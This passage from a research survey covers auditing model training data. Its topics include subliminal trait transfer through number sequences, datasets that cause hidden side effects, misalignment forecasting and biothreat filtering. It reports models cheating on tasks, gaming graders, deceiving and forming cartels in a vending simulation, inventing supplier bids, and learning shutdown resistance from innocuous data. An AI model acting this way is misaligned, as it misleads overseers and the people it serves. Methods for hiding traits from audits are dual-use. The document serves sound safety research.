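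Even an accurate log of cheating is not enough to predict how far the behaviour will spread. The episodes were programming tasks, but the harmful behaviour appeared in tests about blackmail, sabotage and other subjects. The log would record a model learning to cheat both with and without the permissive instruction, even though the wider misalignment differed greatly.

The log must also record which instruction the model had when it wrote each episode. Dubiński and colleagues describe one variant in which MacDiarmid and colleagues took existing episodes, changed the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, and fine-tuned a model on the result. That model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tasks. An auditor who saw only the edited episodes would find cheating paired with permission, as in the runs where permission had worked.

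## Subliminal learning: number sequences that carry a preference

An auditor can see that insecure code is bad, even without knowing what training on it will do. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data in which readers find no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

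### From a teacher's numbers to a student's preference

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with two copies of the same model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait, usually through a system prompt about an animal, and ask it to continue short number sequences. A program then discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining requests and answers, without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

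Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter in the original experiment removed 23 to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, giving the teachers a preference for owls by fine-tuning them on 90 examples about owls. When asked to choose an animal, students trained on the teachers' numbers mentioned an owl in 55.6% of answers, compared with none of 300 answers from the untrained model.

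Vo and colleagues then had each student write numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, and continued for ten generations. The last students still mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers. These rates come from three chains. The team chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter, so an average teacher might give different results.

Training on numbers alone does not cause the change. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how students' activations moved during training. When the numbers came from a teacher with an animal prompt, the students' activations moved steadily in the direction that the prompt had moved the teacher's. They hardly moved in that direction when the teacher's prompt was neutral.

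Skills can pass between models in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it respond to unrelated instructions. A student trained on those responses improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

### One file, two models

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two student models on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen model had written after being told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other student, Llama-3.1-8B, named it in only a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The team trained each student once per setting, but found a similar gap when they used 200,000 of the sequences and two seeds per student.

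The file was therefore nearly harmless to one model and had a large effect on the other. An auditor could not predict which effect to expect from the file alone. To be useful for assessing this risk, a data audit would have to specify the model that will train on the data.

Hidden preferences pass more easily between model families when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers, but some of this text contains readable clues. Feng and colleagues examined a public dataset from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. Although the dataset had already been filtered for explicit and subtle references, about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge model rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. In one comparison, students named Catholicism about half as often after training on a version of the dataset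 filtered by this judge. Better filtering can therefore remove part of the effect in text, but it did not remove all of it.

### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates its central step. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J be the derivative of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for the inputs on which the student will imitate the teacher. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd.

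The student now takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. With a learning rate of η, its weights change by

η JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of this change with the teacher's shows whether they point in similar directions:

d · (η JᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If that change affects the teacher's outputs on those inputs, the step points partly in the direction of the change.

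For example, suppose the teacher and student each have two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher starts at (0, 0), and training moves it to (0.1, 0). The student then learns to imitate the teacher on the single input (1, 1), taking one step with a learning rate of 0.5. The table compares a student that starts at (0, 0), like the teacher, with one that starts at (0.3, 0).

| Input | Teacher, before and after its training | Student from (0, 0), before and after | Student from (0.3, 0), before and after |
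|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0.05 | 0, −0.1 |

Both students match the teacher perfectly on the training example. On the input (1, 0), which stands in for the question about animals, the first student's output rises as the teacher's did, while the second student's output falls. The same example has opposite effects because the students started with different weights. The problem is worse for models from different families, because their weights do not correspond to each other, so "the same direction" has no meaning.

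### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one small step by the student after a small change in the teacher. Real students take hundreds or thousands of steps, and J changes along the way. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with small image classifiers, students learned more as the teacher's weights moved further from the shared start, but beyond a certain point they learned less.

The teacher's change may also not show in its outputs on the imitation inputs. If the teacher's weights in the two-weight model had moved to (0.1, −0.1), its output on (1, 1) would still be 0, and the student would learn nothing. Zhang and Chen found a similar result with networks that classified both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only its outputs for digits. Small convolutional networks, a standard design for images,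 acquired almost none of the confusion. Narrow networks of a simpler design acquired about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, with a standard error of 16 percentage points.

Even when the inner product is positive, the theorem doesn't determine the size of the effect or the student's answer to a particular question. It also doesn't apply directly to a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, which makes d zero.

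Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for these teachers. They found that an animal prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The student learns a similar vector. Replacing the student's activations along this one direction with those of the original model removed over half of the acquired preference. Across 16 animals, the more strongly steering could produce a preference in the original model, the more strongly that preference tended to transfer (correlation 0.75).

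This account would also explain why the starting model matters, since different models represent the same animal by different vectors. But Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, did not find such a vector in students of prompted teachers, although they found a clear one when the teacher had been steered. Training a vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers also failed to transmit the preference reliably. The two teams used different models and constructed the vectors differently, so the mechanism for prompted teachers remains unsettled.

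### Do the numbers mean anything?

A model told to love cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If associations like this carried the preference, a careful reader could learn to spot them. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal instead comes from accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B.

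This is good evidence that structure without meaning contributes to the effect. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that it does not show such structure explains the whole effect in ordinary models, and they tested only one way of adding noise.

The numbers may carry a preference by accident, but Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that meaning still affects what the student acquires. They measured how training on each teacher's output changed the probability that the student would give each of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. Training on numbers from a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The more similarly two colours affected the teacher's number choices, the more training on the numbers for one tended to raise the probability of the other. The correlation was 0.63 for colours in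 one set of experiments and 0.36 for animals.

In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A developer who knew the teacher's preference and tested students only for that preference could therefore miss the largest change.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is a by-product of a particular training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them:

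W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, where r is the rank. The factor α scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000 numbers. The correction can therefore change the model in only a few directions at once.

Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 examples at a range of ranks. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and was weak at very low and very high ranks. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

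Feng and colleagues replied that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With a separately chosen rate for each rank, the peak disappeared, and the effect was strongest at rank 1. It also appeared in full fine-tuning once the student had enough different examples. Some of their results show how much the outcome depends on the training method and the amount of data:

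| Student's training | Number sequences | Teacher's animal | Answers naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | Cat | 87% |
| All weights | 25,800 | Cat | 3% |
| All weights | 1 million | Owl | 86% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 10,000 | Cat | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large corrections | 10,000 | Cat | 78% |

Other experiments support the reply. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), traits also passed to students under full fine-tuning, though the teachers got those traits from steering vectors instead of prompts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that an image-generating model drew cats more often after full fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats.

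LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, though Nief and colleagues were right that the effect depends heavily on training choices. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rates that gave the strongest preference, so their percentages show what is possible more than what is typical. When they picked the rates at which the model best predicted unseen number sequences, as a developer might, owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank.

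Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of model-written data should consider how developers will use it. The last two rows of the table show why. A developer might add such a penalty to keep fine-tuning from changing the model too much, but here data that had no measurable effect without the penalty had a large effect with it.

### A preference that depends on the prompt

The acquired preference often appears only when the test resembles the training. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which states the model's name and maker. At rank 32, students mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Changing the name in the prompt from "Qwen" to "Claude" for both training and testing raised the students' rate to 74.4%, an effect a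 reader would hardly expect.

A preference that disappears from a model's answers may still be present in its activations. Vo and colleagues tested their tenth-generation students without the default system prompt and found no mention of owls. Yet on every test question, the students' activations were shifted in the direction associated with the preference. When the team added one student's shift to the activations of the untrained model, that model began to mention owls even without the system prompt. A certificate based only on tests without the system prompt would have missed the students' preference, which returned when the default prompt was restored.

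### Auditing the data with the model

If a signal exists only relative to a particular model, an auditor can look for it by running the data through that model. The auditor is then inspecting the model as well as the data, so this is more than a data audit, strictly speaking.

Hadley and Gultepe tried this before any fine-tuning. They fed number sequences to the original model and compared its activations with those for ordinary numbers, but found no sign of the animal. They also calculated the gradients, the directions in which training on the sequences would push the activations. For steered teachers, the gradients aligned with the steering vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. The gradients revealed nothing for prompted teachers. Even the successful cases relied on a list of candidate animals for comparison.

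Gradients can also be used to trace a known preference back to the examples responsible for it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested three such methods on three models. The best method worked well for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, where the 30% of sequences it ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect, but less well for elephants in the same model. In Olmo-3-7B, rankings of whole sequences were no better than chance for most animals. All three methods need a trained model and the name of the trait, so they can help clean a dataset after someone notices a problem but can't detect an unknown one.

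Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method called SALVE that needs neither. It searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the data. In theory, with unlimited data, the average prediction error for a prompt s is

error(s) = constant + KL(answers with the teacher's prompt, answers with s)

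where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero for the teacher's own prompt, which therefore gives the lowest error.

Searching through all possible prompts is impractical, so SALVE first adjusts a block of numbers that takes the place of the prompt's words. It then has the model put this block into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In tests on number sequences that carried a preference for one of four animals, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A similar earlier method succeeded in 7 runs, and seven other methods failed in every run.

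SALVE sometimes detected the trait in data that had not changed the student's behaviour. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained such students, the preference appeared. A detection therefore doesn't establish that a planned training run will transmit the trait, but one student showing no effect doesn't prove the detection false. The method was less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector, and its theoretical basis assumes that the auditor has the model that generated the data.

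In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for unknown traits by comparing several training runs. They fine-tune copies of one model on datasets for different tasks, all generated by the same suspect teacher. A trait that the teacher passes on through everything it writes should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas changes related to a skill should vary from task to task. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of this shared change and exaggerates it. When the trait was a preference for an animal, the model began to mention that animal in answers to unrelated questions.

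Egan and colleagues describe STIFLE as a screening procedure. The procedure always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to examine how the exaggerated model behaves. It can also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others, or one the model needs to do the tasks.

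## Claude Opus 4.7's business-skills data, and tests of whether experts can foresee such effects

Anthropic designed some of the training for Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, to teach business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, which are other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate the model. With the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic published a report on the model's tests, called the *System Card* (2026). It states that the earlier training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and that Anthropic therefore left it out of Opus 4.8.

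### What removing the training cost

The disclosure comes in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs. The model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices, and its score is the final bank balance. Anthropic reports results at two settings for how much effort the model puts into its decisions:

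| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 finished with 27% less money at high effort and 73% less at maximum effort. Anthropic attributes this to the new model falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals. But its conduct improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and that the testers found none of the deception they had seen before.

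Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026) that the removal also weakened the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The evidence is mixed. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model operated a computer without additional safeguards, and a single attack succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. In a web browser test, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 40.0% against Opus 4.7, although the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not link either result to the missing training.

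This is not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in other ways too. The dishonesty was not unique to Opus 4.7, as Andon Labs had seen deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and in another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. It also returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers while setting a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive simulation.

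Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but does not describe the investigation that led to this finding. In AI research, an environment is usually a simulated task in which the model acts and earns rewards, so the business training probably involved reinforcement learning and not just example answers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes the business dataset as looking like ordinary post-training data, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published the material. The incident shows that training with a sensible purpose had a harmful side effect, but not that a careful reader of the material would have missed the danger.

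### Anthropic's own training data review

The "Training data review" section of the Opus 4.8 system card covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, although its title suggests a data audit. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Software based on Opus 4.7 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

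In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also recovered reference solutions from old versions of files that the task's designers had left accessible.

Nobody could have read these transcripts before training began, which is true of any reinforcement learning run. The review does not cover the pretraining text or the example answers used in fine-tuning. Anthropic uses the review to learn what to look for in the model's behaviour after training.

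### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Outsiders can't test whether people reading the business training data would have foreseen its effect, but researchers can run the same kind of test with data they control. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, did this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Their collection has 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects, whereas earlier researchers had found only dozens, including the insecure code that led to emergent misalignment.

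Each dataset contains about 150 requests and answers and has one of eight target behaviours:

- recommending self-harm
- treating drink-driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- answering as if from the nineteenth century
- becoming distressed when criticized
- favouring academic careers
- siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity

An automated search wrote, rewrote or selected the examples, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B on each candidate dataset, and kept the datasets that made the target behaviour more common.

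To measure a behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave the trained model between 75 and 96 prompts, most of which did not mention it. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. A dataset passed if its average score was above the 95% interval for the untrained model and at least three answers showed some sign of the behaviour. This test is lenient, and many of the effects are modest.

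One of the drink-driving datasets opens with questions about dinners to make from a rotisserie chicken, a substitute for cumin, and how to explain carrying the one in addition. The answers are helpful and mention neither alcohol nor driving. After training on the dataset, the model was asked to plan a Saturday night by someone who had friends visiting and was the one with the car. It suggested a rooftop bar and a makeshift bar in the back seat. The model's average score for this behaviour rose from 0.102 before training to 0.224 after.

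A judge model compared the datasets in pairs and rated many of them as natural as a sample of Tulu 3, a real post-training dataset. The insecure code scored far lower. Machine learning researchers made 84 comparisons of the same kind, agreeing with the judge in 54%, disagreeing in 23%, and seeing no difference in the rest. The ratings therefore partly reflect human opinion, but they do not precisely measure what an auditor would find suspicious.

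### Researchers and a frontier model try to predict the effects

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers and chose 64 datasets that ranged from easy to hard for language models to predict. For each of nine datasets, participants saw ten examples, could open all 150, and predicted which of the eight behaviours the data would produce. One of the nine was an attention check whose examples openly showed the behaviour. Four people failed it, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

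The team originally planned to count only the target behaviour as correct, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. After the study, they discovered that many datasets produced several behaviours. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B twice more on each of the 64 datasets, with different random seeds, and tested for all eight behaviours. Under the new rule, a prediction also counted as correct if it named a behaviour that appeared in both retrained models. Every dataset had at least one such extra behaviour, and on average about half of the eight options counted as correct.

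| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behaviour the data produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The researchers beat guessing by about 8 points under the strict rule and 13 under the generous one. The 95% interval for each margin is about 14 points wide, so their advantage is probably real but could be very small. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, did much better under both rules.

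The generous rule overstates some of this success. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, whatever their target. Someone who always answered "resisting shutdown", without reading the data, would have been right for at least 67% of the datasets, which is more than the researchers managed. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target in 82 of its 192 trials, and in 64 of those it answered "resisting shutdown". The generous rule counted 44 of these answers as correct. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning on their data makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer.

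The strict rule is therefore better evidence of skill. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol found the target more than four times as often as guessing would, so the text of these datasets contains clues that most of the researchers missed. Models could be useful auditors even where human readers are not. But a larger model is not always a better auditor, since the most expensive of three GPT-5.6 models was less accurate than a cheaper one on datasets from two of the search methods.

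Most of the human participants were doctoral students, and they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. Professional auditors with more time might do better. They would probably still struggle with the most natural-looking data, because the participants scored 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets but only 7 points above on the most natural third.

In another way, the task was easier than a real audit. The participants knew that every dataset changed the model's behaviour and had a list of eight possible changes. An auditor of the business-skills training would have had neither. Ye and colleagues tested something closer to this situation by giving Claude Opus 4.8 each complete dataset, without the list, and asking for up to four predicted side effects. Another model then judged the best of its guesses:

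| Match with the target behaviour | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Full | 19% |
| Partial | 37% |
| Weak or ambiguous | 25% |
| None | 19% |

Even with four guesses, the model fully identified the target for only about one dataset in five. In some of its other guesses, it named real side effects that were not the target. Every dataset in the test had an effect, so the test did not measure how often such an auditor would raise false alarms about harmless data.

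### How far the effect belongs to the data

Ye and colleagues tested whether the side effects came from quirks of one small model, which nobody could predict by reading the data. They fine-tuned five other models on every dataset: two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models, the largest with 14 billion weights. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour rose significantly in all five. On the largest model, 82% of the datasets had their effect. They conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which makes predicting them from the data a reasonable goal.

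The datasets here contain ordinary text, and over 90% of them affected each of the Llama models, although the search had used only Qwen. This is some of the strongest evidence in favour of data audits. In subliminal learning from number sequences, by contrast, one file strongly affected a Qwen model but barely affected a Llama model.

The effects that auditors fail to predict are also the least consistent across models. When all three GPT-5.6 models identified the target from the list, 84% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 53% when none of the three did. Consistency also varied by behaviour, as 85% of the nineteenth-century datasets affected every model but only 55% of the drink-driving ones did.

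The 72% may also overstate how much depends on the particular dataset. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can push some behaviours above the threshold they had used. For a later version of the collection, they trained 40 models on random samples of Tulu 3 and required each new dataset to exceed the average of those models by three standard deviations. The later version has 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviours, including climate denial and wrong answers to school mathematics. The transfer figures come from the first version, which used the lower threshold.

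The team then fine-tuned the original small model again on each of 540 datasets from the later version. With the same data and training settings, only 66% passed the stricter test a second time, and only 75% even rose above the untrained model's normal range. Datasets that failed the second time tended to have had weaker effects the first time. Some had probably passed at first partly by luck, as will happen in a search through thousands of candidates.

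Effect sizes were much more stable than the pass marks suggest. Scores from the first and second rounds of training correlated at 0.96, though part of this may reflect differences between the 18 behaviours. An auditor could therefore hope to rank datasets by risk, but it would be harder to certify that a weak effect is absent, because the next training run could move its score across the threshold.

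In the repeated runs, 96% of the datasets that produced their target behaviour again also produced at least one other of the 18 behaviours, and the average was four. An auditor who correctly predicts one side effect has therefore usually missed others.

### Looking at the data through the model

Language models can read a dataset and guess its effect, but researchers can also measure how the model to be trained responds to the data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Persona Vectors*. They choose a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. They instruct the model to show the trait in one set of answers and avoid it in another, then subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first to get a direction inside the model, called a persona vector.

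To screen a dataset, they compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = the average over all examples of (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v

Here x is a request, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the untrained model's own answer. The function a gives the model's average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the training answers average 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers to the same requests average 1. The difference of 2 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. If both averages were 3, the requests would already bring out that much sycophancy, so the training answers would add little.

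In the team's experiments, datasets with a larger projection difference tended to produce models that showed more of the trait. The method also caught problematic examples in real chat data that a language-model filter had missed. But an auditor needs access to the model's activations and must decide in advance which traits to measure. With Opus 4.7, someone would have had to think of checking business training for dishonesty.

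In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) also use a model's internal activations to predict which behaviours post-training will produce. They study preference optimization, the stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They analyse the activations with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept, and sparse autoencoders, which break the activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They then use these measurements to change what the model learns from the data. A developer who has the weights could use this method to keep a useful dataset while removing a side effect, but an outside auditor who has only the data could not.

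### Forecasting misalignment before training

Outsiders cannot see the activations of most commercial models. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind persona vectors, therefore tried in *Alignment Forecasting* to predict misalignment from the text of the data and a few facts about the model. Each question in their benchmark names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on that dataset will significantly increase that failure.

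The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of a particular failure, written so that a safety monitor does not flag them. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections. Some of these are clean, and in the rest bad examples make up 10, 25 or 50% of the data.

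To find the correct answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. A failure counted only if the increase in its rate was statistically significant and larger than the changes harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. The forecasting test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen during its own training. The failure appeared in about 22% of these cases.

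Their best forecaster combines four numbers:

- α: how often this type of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- γ: how strongly the data pushes towards this failure, as rated by a language model
- B: the highest such rating for any of the failures
- b: how often the model already chose the misaligned answer before training

To obtain the ratings, GPT-5 searches the dataset, typically reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a report on what it finds. A language model then scores the report for each type of failure. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, turns the four numbers into a probability:

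p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = c₀ + c₁α + c₂γ + c₃B + c₄b

The constants c₀ to c₄ come from the earlier fine-tuning runs. Of the two ratings of the data, B has almost all the influence on the forecast. The forecaster therefore mostly measures whether a dataset is generally corrupting, rather than whether it teaches one particular failure.

The main measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

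| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model that will be trained, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A language model fine-tuned on earlier results | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.80 |

On a version of the test in which half the cases were failures, the regression was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly, was right 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Its success on the datasets from Ye and colleagues came on a different task, choosing which effect a dataset had, given that it had one. This test required it to decide whether a particular failure would appear at all, which is closer to what a certificate requires.

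The regression also gives more realistic probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Forecasting 22% for every question would score about 0.17, and the regression scored 0.134. Even with the four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast, although it ranked the cases well.

If the regression is right 69.7% of the time both when the failure appears and when it does not, and failures occur in 22% of cases, then about 11% of the cases it calls safe would still fail, as would about 39% of those it flags. Data that passes would have about half the overall failure rate, which could help a developer decide where to test first, but 11% is far too high for a regulator to certify the data.

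Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, an ordinary post-training collection that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. A language model used the forecaster's findings to remove suspicious examples. On the multiple-choice tests, the cleaned data caused the least misalignment in three of four models and tied for the least in the fourth. The results were mixed when cleaning was compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

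All these forecasts concern supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on reinforcement learning, which is probably how Opus 4.7 learned its business skills.

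## Filtering pretraining data: where a data audit does support a claim about behaviour

Showing that a model lacks some specialist knowledge is easier than predicting a dataset's side effects, because a model can't recall a fact that its training data neither state nor imply. The best evidence that this works in practice comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before pretraining.

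### Removing text about biological threats

The team used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology, and kept 6,178 terms typical of such papers. A program then flagged every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder one kept those that a small classifier labelled harmless. Even the version that needed more compute added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

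O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a safer stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model judged each option without seeing the others.

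| Test | No filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related questions, options judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score 25% on the threat-related questions, so the filtered model showed no knowledge in the second version. Its higher score in the first may partly reflect clues in the answer options. The team also trained models with other combinations of the two filters. All four filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% across the two versions, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model, so the result probably does not depend on one lucky training run.

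### Why ignorance is easier to certify than conduct

Suppose a fact is one of N equally likely possibilities, such as a code that someone drew at random, and nothing in the training data S depends on it. If the developer's other choices don't depend on it either, then neither does the trained model f = A(S, r, h). When the model guesses the code,

chance of a correct guess = 1/N

This holds for every seed, data order and type of chip, so inferring a property of the model from a property of the data is sound. Guessing among four options with no clues gives the right answer 25% of the time, which is close to the filtered model's score when it judged the options separately.

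A model can infer some real facts from related material, which it could not do with a random code. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences after removing the viral ones. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they still became better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, although the improvement was only about 36% of that in unfiltered models (95% interval 13 to 60%). The models had evidently learned something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms.

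A data audit does not give even this much support to a claim about conduct. If a model knows nothing about a virus, its answers about the virus will be wrong or useless, which is what the developer wanted. But a model that has never read about honesty in AI systems still has to answer questions it could lie about, and the rest of its training determines whether it does.

As a related explanation, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that exact scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests need no precise knowledge and can arise from many sources. They cite earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less resistant to attacks, but their own experiments cover only knowledge.

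### Conditions for a claim of ignorance

The filter has to catch nearly all the relevant text. On a labelled test set, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98.2% of the threat-related documents, although 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. At that rate, it would leave about 1,800 of every 100,000 relevant documents in the corpus. The error rate on ordinary web pages could be higher, because many of the labelled examples were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The filter also suited the test unusually well, since its terms came from a collection that included papers the test questions were based on.

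Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how labelling errors affect filtering by removing medical text and deliberately adding mistakes to the labels. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a 2025 paper on an alternative method, notes that filtering fails when developers identify only half of the harmful examples.

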